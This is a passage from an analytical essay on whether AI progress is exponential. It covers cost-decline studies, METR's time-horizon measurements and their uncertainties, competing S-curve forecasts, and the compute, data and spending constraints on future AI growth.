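These results complicate Novella's objection in The NESS that exponential growth is not a general rule. Nagy and colleagues found that costs often fall roughly exponentially, in computing and elsewhere. But the rates vary enormously. The table gives average rates from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), converted into yearly percentages and halving times.

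| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | 10% | 7 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

An exponential fall in cost doesn't imply a technological revolution, since milk has also become cheaper on an exponential curve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant decline, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster who picks a new technology today doesn't know whether its cost will fall.

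Farmer and Lafond also asked how wrong an exponential forecast is likely to be. The usual method draws a straight line through the logarithm of cost and treats each year's deviation as temporary. They instead used a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is that year's random shock. A bad year moves the whole future path, because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. Shocks accumulate, so the error widens with distance. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock and the forecaster has m past yearly changes to learn from, the average squared error τ years ahead is

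K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates long forecasts that rest on short records. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of costs and estimated K at 0.24, which gives these results:

| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Typical error, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
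| 10 | 150-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 3.9-fold |

The ten-year error is small, equivalent to less than two years of progress. Farmer and Lafond's preferred version lets good and bad years come in runs, which makes the errors somewhat larger. With only six years of records, the ten-year error would be 6.4-fold. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies tend to have larger yearly shocks. The short record and the larger shocks are both reasons to expect wider errors for a young, fast trend than for transistors.

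Farmer and Lafond included some trends that broke in their tests, and concluded that such breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. That is reassuring for a typical technology over ten or twenty years, but many of their records cover fewer than twenty years, so the tests include few long exponentials approaching their ceiling.

### Each doubling took more research

Moore's law looks effortless on a graph because the graph leaves out the work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They separate growth into two parts:

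growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

To estimate the second part, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers and divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, this measure of research effort rose 18-fold while chips kept doubling at about the same rate. Research productivity must therefore have fallen 18-fold, halving about every ten years. At 2014 productivity, the 1971 research workforce would have needed about 36 years for one doubling.

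The increase is between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which research is counted, so even the lowest estimate is large. Intel's research grew about 350-fold, but this mostly reflects how small the company was in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. The estimates may also omit some early spending by firms that later disappeared, which would exaggerate the rise.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to saying that improving chips has become "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling, to 64 million, took more people than the first. The objection to the word is fair, since a researcher today adds far more transistors than one did in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For chips it is, and that is what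 matters to anyone who wants to extend an exponential curve.

The same pattern appears outside computing. Between 1969 and 2009, research aimed at improving corn seed rose 23-fold, while corn yields grew no faster than before. Chips differ from corn mainly in how quickly they improved and in how much companies were willing to spend to keep them improving. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, reaching around $14 billion by 2015. Companies could afford this because better chips attracted more buyers. Companies also helped make Moore's law come true by treating it as a target and planning their research to meet it.

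### When buyers have enough

An exponential can also stop while the technology still has room to improve. In the 2000s Brooks ran a large computing laboratory at MIT, and he used the iPod, Apple's music player, to show sponsors how fast things were changing. About $400 bought 10 gigabytes of storage in 2003, 20 in 2004, 40 in 2005, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. This was a perfect exponential, with one more data point than Moore had in 1965.

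Ten more doublings would have produced an iPod with about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017. The largest iPhone that year had 256, and the largest iPod had 128, less than the 160 in the 2007 model. Brooks argues that customers stopped asking for more because 160 gigabytes could hold any reasonable person's music collection. Another reason is probably that the 2007 iPod used a small hard disk, while the later devices used flash memory, which was more expensive per gigabyte but made them thinner and sturdier. Either way, buyers had started to want something other than more storage, much as airlines came to want fuel economy more than speed.

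The iPod's storage was a feature of one product, and memory for other uses kept getting cheaper after 2007. Moore's law lasted longer partly because it didn't depend on one product. When people had enough of one thing chips could do, companies found other uses for chips.

### What AI would have to share with chips

AI already has some of these advantages. It runs on chips, so it benefits from any further progress in them, and its developers have been willing to spend. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that training compute has grown far faster than Moore's law. But compute is an input, like the researchers in Bloom and colleagues' study, so AI's progress is comparable to that of chips only if its capabilities also improve steadily.

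In 2017, Brooks doubted that AI was improving exponentially. He called the success of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, an isolated event thirty years in the making, and saw no process like the halving of electrons in chips that would drive regular progress. AI has since improved much more steadily than his description suggests, but his demand for a mechanism is still reasonable. Chip designers knew what they were halving, why a smaller transistor would still work, and roughly how far they could shrink it before reaching the scale of atoms. Anyone who claims that AI will follow the same path should be able to say what is doubling and how long it can continue.

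The comparison also has to cover effort and demand. If AI improves with accumulated work, as Wright's law and the chip research figures suggest, its progress will slow when the work stops growing, even if no technical limit is near. A forecaster who extends an AI trend by ten years is then also predicting ten more years of growing spending, and should say who will pay for it.

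## Is AI progress exponential, and could we tell if it were about to flatten?

Brooks asked what is doubling in AI, and the best-known answer is the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit, has tracked this length for models going back to 2019. By this measure, progress has been exponential so far and has probably sped up since 2024. But the curve doesn't show whether progress is about to flatten, because an S-curve well below its ceiling is almost identical to an exponential.

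### How METR measures the time horizon

Most AI tests report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly, which cannot exceed 100%. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

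METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks that range from one-second choices to projects of more than 20 hours. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If there are no successful attempts, a researcher estimates the time. Each AI model then tries each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

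For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would pass about 78% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks.

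Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line to the leading models. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that exponential growth fitted the models released from 2019 to early 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did.

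A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people. The people METR times start each task with no background on it, like new employees, so someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

### From minutes to hours

The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models. OpenAI made GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5, and Anthropic made the Claude models.

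| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5–66 h |
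| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 h | outside the reliable range |

The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the figures for late 2025 are probably a little high. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

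The horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. Estimates of its current growth rate depend on where the trend line starts. The table shows METR's January doubling times and, for comparison, the four-month figure from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The last column shows when the horizon, starting from Opus 4.6, would reach 167 hours, about a month of work.

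| Line fitted to | Doubling time | Growth per year | One month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | early 2028 |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | mid-2027 |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |
| Later reading | about 4 months | 8-fold | May 2027 |

Two people can therefore agree that the horizon is growing exponentially and still disagree by a year about when it will reach a month.

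### Did the growth speed up?

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on which tasks it uses. For models since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

The old task set also had few tasks at the lengths that mattered most. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that the leading models' horizons moved through in 2025. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical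 artefact.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the original paper's main authors, accepts much of this. Error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so a 10% or 20% gap between two models means little. Comparisons between models are still somewhat more precise than the separate error bars suggest, because all the models face the same tasks. The tasks also span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, so even sizeable errors in timing the tasks barely change the slope over many years, and the long trend is much more certain than any recent change of pace.

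There is still reasonable evidence for some acceleration. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, before METR changed its tasks. Early in 2026, a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of that year. By May, METR estimated that Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

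Faster growth may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies already use a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's plot shows both as the same tenfold gain. By Lee's figures, the leading model's time horizon took 21 months to grow from GPT-4's 4 minutes to 40 minutes, which it reached in December 2024. It then grew another eightfold in about a year. If Fithian is right, the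 second gain was harder as well as faster, and METR's plot understates how much progress sped up.

### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

METR can measure a model's horizon properly only if it fails at enough of the long tasks. Most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR introduced its new set, it wrote that even this one has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't complete. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for just five of those. In May 2026, METR added Mythos to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

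With so few failures, the estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows what different choices do to the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 h |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Leave out the tasks that METR has published | 7 h 11 min |
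| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | about 10–11 h |
| Correct for errors in task times | perhaps 8 h, but anywhere from 5 to 12 h |

In the second row, better performance counterintuitively produces a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and because METR's curve has only one steepness parameter, it can fit those failures only by becoming shallower everywhere, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

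Errors in estimating task times also tend to make the longest estimates too long. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. With errors that large, many tasks will rank among the longest because researchers overestimated them.

Most of these changes lower the estimate for Opus 4.6, though METR's author thinks the revised estimates generally stay within the published interval. The main uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set. This makes the last two rows of the series poor evidence about the shape of the curve, though it doesn't imply that Opus 4.6 is worse than its predecessors.

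METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents the new results. According to Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

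### Do other measures agree?

METR looked for the same pattern outside software in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covers fields such as self-driving and visual computer use, although much of that data is less robust. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed widely in length. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons in two fields both double every four months, a 100-fold gap puts one field a little over two years behind the other.

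Models seem to do worse on work inside AI companies than METR's chart suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about how their staff use AI. He calculated that models completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% reliability. He estimates that forecasts based on METR's chart would give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

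Slow growth would be a problem for the exponential claim, but a low level alone would not, since a 40-fold gap is only about five doublings. The record covers only a few months, though, and researchers may give a model harder or vaguer tasks once it can do the simple ones. METR avoids that problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than real work.

### The scale decides what looks exponential

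Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Naam notes that it has been rising for years in a roughly straight line. This linear trend and METR's exponential one can both describe the same progress.

Among the models METR has tested, Naam reports, about five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. As a formula, with c as a constant:

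index = c + 5 × log₂(horizon)

The index rises by 5 points each time the horizon doubles, whether from 1 hour to 2 or from 4 hours to 8. A horizon that doubles every four months therefore raises the index by 15 points a year. The same progress is an exponential curve on a graph of hours and a straight line on a graph of the index.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither plot shows "capability" itself. To say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, we would need a scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as one extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI. Lewis adds that benchmarks may only be able to show that one model is better than another, not how much better.

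This is a good reason to distrust the claim that AI capability is growing exponentially. It doesn't affect the narrower claim that the time horizon is growing exponentially, because two hours really is twice as long as one hour. It also matters less for forecasts, because if AGI corresponds to a particular time horizon, it also corresponds to a particular index score, and AI will reach both on the same day.

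How surprising a model looks can depend on the measure, though. In May 2026 many people took METR's estimate for Mythos as a sign that AI had broken away from its trend. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on Epoch's index.

### Is it faster than exponential?

METR's *Time horizon limitations* gives a reason to expect growth to eventually become faster than exponential, with doubling times that keep shrinking. An AGI could presumably do a task of any length that people can do, so its time horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. It is unclear from this argument when the change would begin. In one forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group, fully automated coding arrives between 2028 and 2050 depending on how quickly doublings get easier, and there is little data on that.

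Orban (2025) claims in *Jolting Technologies* that the acceleration of AI progress may already be increasing, which would show up as a positive third derivative. This test is too easy to pass. An ordinary exponential e^(kt) passes, because its third derivative, k³e^(kt), is always positive. So does t³, which grows more slowly than any exponential, and so does an S-curve until it reaches about 21% of its ceiling. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative is not enough to make doubling times shrink. He also provides no evidence from actual AI systems. He tested his method only on simulated data, where it found 85% of real cases and raised false alarms in 15% of the others when the data were noisy.

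Better evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR's researchers studied internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on the company's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). On an index like Epoch's, where a straight line means a constant doubling time, doubling the slope halves the doubling time.

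Outsiders can't check this well. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration only becomes clear when unreleased models are included. With public models alone, he says, someone could still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Even if the whole figure is right, the slope may have changed only once, and the index may follow the new, steeper line from now on without accelerating further.

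### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

The opposite possibility is that AI is on an S-curve. Another way to write the logistic curve shows the date of its inflection point, t₀:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is still the ceiling, and r is the early growth rate, so the early doubling time is d = ln 2 / r. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so we can ignore the 1:

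h(t) ≈ K · e^(−rt₀) · e^(rt)

This is an ordinary exponential in which the ceiling K and the inflection date t₀ appear only in the product K · e^(−rt₀). If we double K and move t₀ one doubling time later, the first factor doubles and the second halves, so the early curve stays the same. It also stays the same if the ceiling is 1,000 times higher and the inflection point comes about ten doubling times later. We can therefore estimate the product from early data, but not K itself.

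The difference between the curves becomes visible only as the S-curve nears its ceiling. The S-curve is below the exponential it started from by a fraction h/K, where h is its current value and K is the ceiling, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% below. The table shows how this would look for horizons that start at one hour and double every four months.

| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 h | Ceiling of 100 h |
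|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| 8 | 4 h | 4 h | 3.8 h |
| 16 | 16 h | 15.7 h | 13.8 h |
| 24 | 64 h | 60 h | 39 h |
| 32 | 256 h | 204 h | 72 h |
| 40 | 1,024 h | 506 h | 91 h |

At 16 hours, where METR's old tasks stopped being reliable, all three horizons are within 14% of one another. METR's error bars are about a factor of two, so it could not have distinguished a ceiling of 100 hours from no ceiling. For a single model, the gap between the horizons with and without a ceiling reaches a factor of two only when the horizon is half the ceiling (h = K/2). This is the inflection point, by which point the slowdown is well under way.

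Comparing several models can give an earlier warning, because the doubling time lengthens as the ceiling approaches. It equals d / (1 − h/K), where d is the doubling time far below the ceiling and h/K is the fraction of the ceiling reached. This is 11% longer than d at a tenth of the ceiling, twice d at half and ten times d at nine tenths. If d is four months, going from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it takes about 13 months. That is long enough to notice a slowdown if companies release many models and the tests are good, but models that beat or miss the trend by chance could hide it for much of that time.

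*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's January data: an exponential, two faster-than-exponential curves and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed enormously. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month. When a METR researcher objected that the other shapes would not fit AI models from before 2023, the author added those models and still found little difference in fit.

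Similarly, METR says it did not fit an S-curve because tiny changes in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. It also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing. Both points are fair, but the second is weak evidence against a ceiling, since no slowdown would be visible yet if the ceiling were ten times today's horizon.

### Two S-curves from Wharton

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowdown might already have started. They fitted two statistical models to METR's old estimates for 15 leading AI models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and got different predictions from each.

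The first is a simple S-curve with an inflection point on 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing for eight months when the paper came out. On METR's old tasks, the leading horizons just before and after that date were 94 minutes and 109 minutes. The curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so it would be roughly three and a half hours.

This curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimise squared errors in the horizon, while METR minimised squared errors in its logarithm. If a curve misses GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes by half and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by a tenth, the squared errors are about 7 and 300, so the proportionally smaller error counts more than 40 times as much. The simple S-curve therefore mainly describes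 the last few models, while METR's line has to fit all seven years. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable number.

The second model starts from a theory. Ge and colleagues divide an AI system's ability into that of a base model, which learns from large amounts of text, and reasoning, which companies began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the two multiply:

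horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without it. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress looked like one exponential because reasoning began improving rapidly just as gains from base models were slowing. Kurzweil also describes progress as stacked S-curves, but he is confident that another curve will always arrive, which is not part of this account. If this account is right, extending METR's line means assuming there will be more breakthroughs as large as reasoning.

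The two-part model had a squared error of 204, also lower than METR's, but it has more adjustable numbers, and Ge and colleagues measured each model's error on the same data they had used to fit it. Its forecast stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026, then levels off while METR's line keeps rising.

### How the forecasts did

The simple S-curve failed quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, which was already out but not among the 15 models, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's old tasks, well above the implied ceiling. Opus 4.6 came out within days of the paper and had a horizon of 12 hours on the new tasks. Switching tasks had raised METR's estimates for recent models by 7% to 55%. Even if the new tasks inflated Opus 4.6's horizon by the full 55%, it would have been nearly 8 hours on the old ones, more than twice the ceiling. The same adjustment puts Mythos's horizon above 10 hours.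 The uncertainty intervals for the two Opus models are wide enough that neither result would be conclusive alone, but three leading models in a row exceeded the ceiling.

The two-part model is harder to test, because its predictions before July were much the same as METR's line. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would have reached only about six and a half hours by July 2026, a level Opus 4.6 had probably passed in February. Both the two-part model and the exponential it was meant to challenge were therefore too pessimistic about the first half of the year.

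Unlike the exponential forecasts, the model from Ge and colleagues predicted that growth would slow after mid-2026. METR's November results count against this prediction, since they show some capabilities still improving exponentially more than four months after the forecasts diverge. It is too soon to be sure, because growth slows gradually after an inflection point. The idea behind the model could also be right even if the dates are wrong. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are. They did show this, although their own forecast was also fragile.

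### Scott Alexander's rule for guessing how long a trend will last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who dismiss AI forecasts on the grounds that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. He agrees that it does, but points out that the change needn't come just when somebody is making a forecast.

Alexander gives two examples from outside AI. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that countries' falling birth rates were about to level off, but they have kept falling. The World Energy Outlook has repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, but it has continued. His third example is the Wharton paper, and he shows that the next AI model landed far above the paper's curve.

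These examples show that forecasters can predict the end of a trend too early, even several times in a row. Alexander chose them because the forecasts were wrong, so they don't show how often this happens. A forecaster who extended the airspeed record in 1965 would have made the opposite mistake of expecting a trend to continue when it was about to flatten.

He thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what is driving it. For people who can't, he recommends a rule called Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. It follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted T years so far, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

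s / (T + s)

When s equals T, this is one half. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes T seven years. The trend therefore has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two more years and an even chance of lasting at least until 2033.

The result depends on when the trend began. If the relevant trend is reasoning models, which started in September 2024, the chance that it ends within two years rises to about 55%. If it is AI research since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the chance falls to 3%. Alexander admits that the choice of 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between these dates.

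The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People started arguing about METR's chart because the growth had become dramatic. If trends attract the most attention late in their lives, the rule will overestimate how long they have left. In 1965, when airspeed records had been rising for 59 years, the rule would have given a 16% chance that they would peak within 11 years. They peaked in 1976. One unlikely outcome doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but this rule uses only a trend's age, so it couldn't account for heat, drag or the price of titanium.

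The rule also doesn't predict what follows the trend. Growth could level off, continue more slowly or speed up, and any of these would end the present exponential.

Alexander uses the rule to put the burden of proof on sceptics. If they say AI will never reach some level, he wants them either to produce a model of what is driving progress or to accept the rule's estimate. That is a fair demand, but people who say AI will reach that level should also explain what is driving progress. Both groups have some evidence to work with, since companies report how much they spend on AI and forecasters can estimate how fast companies can build data centres.

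## What keeps AI progress going, and could it speed itself up?

AI progress will continue on its current trend only as long as the causes of that trend persist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind Epoch's index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They extended the index's trend to October 2028, when the leading models would have a time horizon of about 17 weeks, but they warn that this forecast ignores what drives the trend. The main drivers are computing power, better algorithms and data, all of which cost money. AI systems have also begun to do some of the research that improves AI, which could accelerate progress even if spending stopped growing.

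### Compute and algorithms

Genewein and colleagues divide the past decade's growth into three factors. Each year, the computing that chips deliver per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, and spending on chips about 2.5-fold. Together these account for nearly all of the fourfold yearly growth in training compute, which Epoch AI estimates is closer to fivefold.

The remaining factor is algorithmic efficiency. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing, and Genewein and colleagues use a threefold gain each year as a cautious estimate. A company whose algorithms become three times as efficient gets as much from its old chips as it would from three times as many. The three factors therefore multiply to give the growth in "effective compute":

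1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11 times per year

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. The compute needed to match a well-known image-recognition program from 2012 fell about 3-fold a year, while an estimate that combines many recent benchmarks is about 6-fold a year. The price of running a model that reaches a given test score has fallen 5-fold to 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because companies have undercut one another.

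An estimate is also higher if it tracks how cheaply newcomers can match an existing model, because they can train on that model's answers. Doing so helps much less in building a model better than any that exists.

AI needs these multiplying inputs because each improvement takes far more compute than the one before. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. As a formula, this is roughly

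error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

If compute grows fourfold a year, a million-fold increase takes ten years. AI could become more than twice as useful in that decade, since small reductions in error have come with large gains in what models can do. But progress would slow if companies added the same amount of compute each year instead of multiplying it.

### Data

Language models learn first from text that people have written. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Each year's new books and scientific papers add little to what people have already published.

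Companies have partly got round this with reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts instead of from more human text. But the attempts have to be quick and cheap to check, as they are in maths and much of programming. In 80,000 Hours's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord thinks that an AI learning to run a profitable café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

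A shortage of data could therefore slow AI in some fields and hardly affect it in others. AI research is one of the better-placed fields because AI agents can change a program, run it and see whether it improved. Biology is worse placed, since many of its experiments are slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

### Chips, power and money

In early 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated how far chip manufacturing and electricity supply would let AI grow. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company made all the leading AI chips. Todd thought it could comfortably make five times as many, but that making 50 times as many would be a huge challenge. If sales continued at the same rate, AI chips would use over 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need over 40%. Companies can build more power plants and chip factories, but both take years.

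The money is easier to work out. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. Much of this pays for data centres and the chips inside them. If it grew by 77% a year for four more years, it would reach

$725 billion × 1.77⁴ ≈ $7.1 trillion a year

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The table assumes that it grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

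| Year | Spending by the four firms | World output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $120 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $132 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | $146 trillion | 4.9% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | $161 trillion | 14% |
| 2036 | $219 trillion | $195 trillion | 112% |

The figure in the last row is impossible, so the growth has to slow before then. The 2030 figure is possible in principle, but the firms would need to earn the money back. If the equipment lasted five years, they would need about $1.4 trillion a year in extra profit to recover what they spent in 2030, not counting interest.

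Spending growth could slow sharply without an AI crash. If their spending grew 20% a year, the four firms would still spend $1.5 trillion in 2030, twice as much as in 2026 but only about a fifth of the extrapolated figure.

### If spending levels off

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that AI would keep improving quickly even if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Algorithms would still improve by a factor of 3 each year and hardware by a factor of 1.4, so effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years.

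The weak point is the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, and companies have been hiring many more researchers. If the numbers of chips and researchers stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow too. The table shows how much this matters, using the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues.

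| Case | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors continue | 11-fold | 11 months |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 18 months |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year | 2.3-fold | 2.8 years |
| Only chips improve | 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |

*Slowdown After 2028* expects something like the slower cases unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Without that success, it forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly than it does now, so scaling that recently took about six years would take 20 to 25.

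### Todd's and Ord's dates

Todd expected the drivers to last until 2028 and perhaps until 2032. He thought large technology companies could afford $10 billion training runs by 2028. The next tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that, trillions. Companies would also run short of researchers because, as with chips, each new improvement takes more research effort than the last. OpenAI had already grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000.

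He concluded that by around 2030 either AI would be contributing enough to research to sustain progress, or progress would start to slow, and he gave the two outcomes roughly even odds. Investment has since grown quickly. The four firms plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, though this pays for much more than one training run. The rise in investment makes it more plausible that growth will last until 2028, but it also means that another tenfold increase will cost trillions sooner.

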